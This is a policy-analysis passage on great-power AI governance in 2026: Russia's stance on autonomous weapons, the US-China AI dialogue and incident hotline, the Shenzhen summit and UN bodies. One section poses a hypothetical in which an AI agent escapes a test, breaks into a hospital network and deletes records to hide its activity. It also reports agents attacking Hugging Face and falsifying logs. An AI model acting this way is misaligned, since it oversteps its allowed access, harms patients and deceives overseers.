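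The paper is less convincing on accidents. It rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjects for the UN talks because it considers them subjective and not legal terms, yet it names greater reliability and fault tolerance as ways of keeping weapons under human control. It also lists realistic tests, trained operators, the ability to switch a weapon off, and limits on the weapon's targets, range and time in operation. These are sensible precautions, but each state would choose its own, and any exchange of information would be voluntary. Russia also says that human control need not always be direct, so a person might not have to approve each attack.

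Russia's votes at the UN are consistent with this position. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted by 152 to 4 to ask for a report on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voting against. A year later, 166 states supported further consultations, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed them. In November 2025, 156 countries supported the next resolution in committee, and the United States joined Russia among the five that opposed it.

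A consensus rule protects a minority from rules it has not accepted, but also gives every participant a veto. The expert group that Russia prefers works this way, and produced no treaty between 2017 and 2025.

### What a trailing state can still do

Military accidents can happen without frontier models. In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm and told his superiors. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. If an army used unreliable AI to interpret such signals and left its officers less time to question them, a similar mistake could start a war. Although Russia's chatbots are behind, it has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, so its partners in any agreement have an interest in how carefully it tests military software.

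Computer attacks can also spread beyond their targets. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software and then spread around the world. It disabled the shipping company Maersk and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. American officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, but Moscow denied responsibility. Russian hackers could now use an open-weight model that is perhaps six months behind the frontier, even if Russia never trained a comparable one.

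Russia has also hidden military accidents since the Soviet cover-up at Sverdlovsk. In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. At first the defence ministry did not mention their deaths or anything nuclear. Within days, several Russian stations stopped sending data to an international network that monitors radiation.

The chemical weapons treaty shows both what inspection can achieve with Russia and its limits. In September 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of almost 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody used the nerve agent Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain concluded that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Moscow denies. If Britain is right, Russia kept at least a small supply that inspectors couldn't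 count. Putin has also dominated the Russian state for more than 25 years, and few people are left who could hold him to a promise.

Russia's importance to an AI agreement depends on what the agreement covers. The United States and China could limit the training of frontier models without Russia for some time, because Russia lacks the chips to take advantage of their restraint. They would have to track chip exports closely, or a developer could move its work to Russia. Rules on autonomous weapons would be much less useful without Russia, which is using drones on a large scale in Ukraine.

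Russia can obstruct worldwide agreements even where it has little technology to limit, since the G20 works by consensus and Burnham's compact would need its approval. It can also agree to texts that require little of it. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026 all the G20's members, including Russia, backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones. Russia would find it harder to accept the independent checks on developers that Burnham wants, because in its UN paper it opposes international oversight of military AI and leaves the regulation of companies in that field to each state.

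## What the rival governments have agreed

The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and China have all accepted general statements in favour of safe AI, but nothing they have agreed requires them to test a model or withhold one. The most specific promises are between the United States and China, which agreed in 2026 to discuss AI's risks and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. They have published little about how the channel would work.

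### Early statements

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Russia did not take part. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional, and resolved to study the risks together. The declaration has no legal force, and nobody checks whether its signatories follow it. The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, including the United States and China.

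The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and signed nothing. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the American side raised the misuse of AI by China and others, while Beijing protested against American restrictions. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates had treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and had quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

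In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under their statement, an AI system could still interpret satellite warnings or recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision, so it was narrower than the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control that the Los Angeles Times describes. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify this. Britain had made a similar pledge with France and the United States in 2022, and Russia was not part of either statement.

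China signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement set no tests or limits, so a government could have signed it without changing anything. The refusals are therefore better evidence of the two governments' attitudes to international rules than of their views on safety. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

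### Joint tests among friendly institutes

Of the four governments, only those of the United States and the United Kingdom belong to the international network of testing institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, institutes tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the results. In a 2025 exercise, institutes tested AI agents, including whether the agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud.

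These exercises have improved test methods, but no member has to stop a model because of a result. They also show how much work a common standard would take. Even institutes from friendly countries have to agree on settings and scoring before they can compare results, so American and Chinese testers could not simply accept each other's word that a model had passed.

### The September agreement

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing Biden's talks with China. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals and they began to explore an emergency channel. But in May Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, said that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on governing AI. By July the two governments were planning a dialogue. Asia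 Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared losing the AI race.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Just before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead spoke of keeping AI under human control.

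Each government then published its own list of results. The table compares the seventh point of China's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), with the White House fact sheet, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (Yeni Safak).

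| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Not mentioned | Both sides agreed to use it for "applicable technologies" |

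Both texts have the same substance and the same gaps. Neither limits AI or provides for inspections. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The dispute over the name could cause trouble later, even though it looks trivial and China's foreign ministry said politely that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). If "applicable technologies" means only the most advanced systems, an accident with an ordinary AI agent might count as an incident for Beijing but not for Washington.

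According to the Chinese text, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This second promise may matter as much for AI accidents as the first, because an accident that looked like a military attack would concern generals as well as AI experts. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

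### Bessent's speech on testing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the talks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in early November. He said the two countries expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, but a report by the French agency AFP in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, has the same quotation. Bessent also said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents.

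Chinese officials could learn from the United States how to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which China's compulsory tests leave out, and American officials could learn from China how to run a compulsory testing system.

So far, Bessent has described only an expectation. He did not offer to share test results or give Chinese testers access to American models, and nothing he said would stop the release of a model that failed testing. He also handles trade with China, which makes it easier for Beijing to bring up chips, as it did in Geneva.

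### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. They published no joint text on AI, so the only evidence of what they agreed comes from separate accounts.

The Chinese account is the most cautious. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

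Bessent went further when he spoke to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Sputnik, *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major*, 2026). Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, prints the same statement next to the Chinese one, whose passage on AI does not mention military decisions. The Chinese sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

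Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), a report by NPR). He did not want to extend them to other countries. On the day he met Xi, he also dismissed global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

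If Bessent is right, the understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But its wording is vague. Sputnik summarises it as humans making the final decision, whereas Bessent said only that they should be involved. An officer who watched a system choose targets and could interrupt it would arguably be involved. Bessent also did not define "major", so a drone that picks out a single vehicle might not qualify. An outside observer would find it very hard to tell whether a person had approved a particular attack.

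Putin joined Trump and Xi later that day, and the three issued a declaration promising to reform the United Nations, increase supplies of refined fuel, respect the immunity of state officials from international courts, and hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The nuclear dialogue could include AI in warning systems, but the declaration does not require it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

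It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting of officials. Experts had expected it to be held during or around the Shenzhen summit. The leaders did discuss AI there, but a conversation between presidents would not replace a technical exchange on test methods.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

A hypothetical accident shows what the incident channel would have to do. An American company is testing an AI agent that searches for flaws in software. The agent escapes from the test, enters a Chengdu hospital's network and deletes records to hide its activity. The hospital has to turn ambulances away. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to computers in the United States, where they would also expect an NSA attack to come from.

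Something similar has already happened between allies. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster. VOA also cites a Reuters report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how Beijing or Washington could assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

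The company would first have to notice that its agent was responsible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that they had probably done it. With the same delay, the American government could not warn China about the hospital until the following week. China's cybersecurity rules give operators such as the hospital only hours to report serious incidents, so Beijing would know about the harm long before Washington knew the cause. The two governments would need to use the channel for questions as well as warnings, and American officials would need to know which companies were running dangerous tests so that they could find the answer.

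Once the company knew of an incident, it would have to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Those systems are incomplete. So far, only state laws set out what American developers must report. China has wider reporting duties, but they mostly cover network attacks and service failures. A Chinese developer whose agent had damaged only a foreign hospital might not think these duties applied.

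Officials would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough to report. Triolo considers unauthorised access by an autonomous agent a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, the Americans would have to call as soon as they learned that the agent had entered the Chengdu network, whereas under Chan's they could wait until the hospital stopped working. An early warning might let the hospital disconnect its machines in time, but a low threshold would produce many more calls and reveal more about each country's companies.

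The definition would also have to specify which country an incident belongs to. If a criminal in a third country ran an open-weight Chinese model on rented American computers, the Chinese and American governments might not know who the criminal was. A rule based on where the computers are would put the duty on the country most able to switch them off.

A hotline also needs people to answer it. Triolo thinks the work needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing safety institutes. The fund manager Stephen Wu told AFP that one of the real questions was "who sits at each end". Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

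| What the channel needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| A shared definition of an incident | Neither government has published one |
| Duties on developers to report | Some state laws in the United States; wider rules on network incidents in China |
| Named officials at each end | Neither government has announced any |
| A link between the two militaries | A promise to conclude a memorandum |

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for filling these gaps. Within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and all four countries are parties to it. It covers releases of radioactive material that could significantly affect another state. A government must report such an accident at once, giving its time, place and nature, and must keep a contact point available at all hours. Reports of accidents with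 nuclear weapons are voluntary. An AI agreement could borrow this structure, including the military exemption. However, radiation has the advantage that neighbouring countries can measure it themselves. Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl release before the Soviet Union admitted to an accident.

### What a warning is worth

A call through the channel would still only be a claim. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion in Chengdu was deliberate. It believes that an innocent American government would report the accident 90% of the time, and that a guilty one would falsely report an accident 40% of the time. After such a report, the estimated chance of a deliberate attack should fall to

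0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%.

If the Americans also handed over the agent's records and told the hospital how to stop it, which an attacker might do only 5% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%. If nobody called, it would rise to 72%, even though the American government might be silent only because the company had not told it. These figures are invented, but they show how a channel could increase suspicion if a government promised warnings without first making its companies report.

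The agent's records would be the best proof of innocence, but also the most sensitive thing to hand over. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect what they share. The exercises that Xiao of Tsinghua proposed could help them work out those protections before a real emergency.

Political quarrels are another danger. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The next quarrel may be over chips. The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the American rule of 16 November on remote access to chips. The two countries' trade truce also expires on 10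 January 2027 unless they extend it.

American analysts expect little more than talk for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But he thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start by discussing how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

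These expectations are low, but the channel doesn't depend on a broader settlement. Each side would want to know whether a hospital failure was an accident, even if it wanted to win the AI race. China's position has also changed since Geneva, where its delegates reportedly dismissed the danger of runaway AI. Xi now raises that danger himself.

### The United Nations and the G20

Neither Russia nor Britain is part of the American-Chinese arrangements. The United Nations is one of the few places where all four governments discuss AI. In March 2024 its General Assembly adopted a non-binding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and in July it adopted a Chinese one, also non-binding, on helping poorer countries build their AI abilities.

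In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write an annual summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and researchers. Its first sessions are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can inspect a company or instruct a government. The panel could still be useful to the rivals, because findings from a group with both American and Chinese members would be harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda.

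The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 and called it an overreach by the United Nations. China, Russia and American allies in Europe voted in favour. China presents the United Nations as the proper centre of AI governance, where it can count on support from many developing countries. Russia accepts the civilian panel but opposes a new UN body on military AI. Britain wants common global standards but is pursuing them mainly through the G20 and its own testing institute.

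G20 leaders are due to meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump and Xi could meet there for the fourth time in 2026. Britain will attend, but it is uncertain whether Putin will accept Trump's invitation, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Putin said in Shenzhen that his decision would depend on the situation in Russia.
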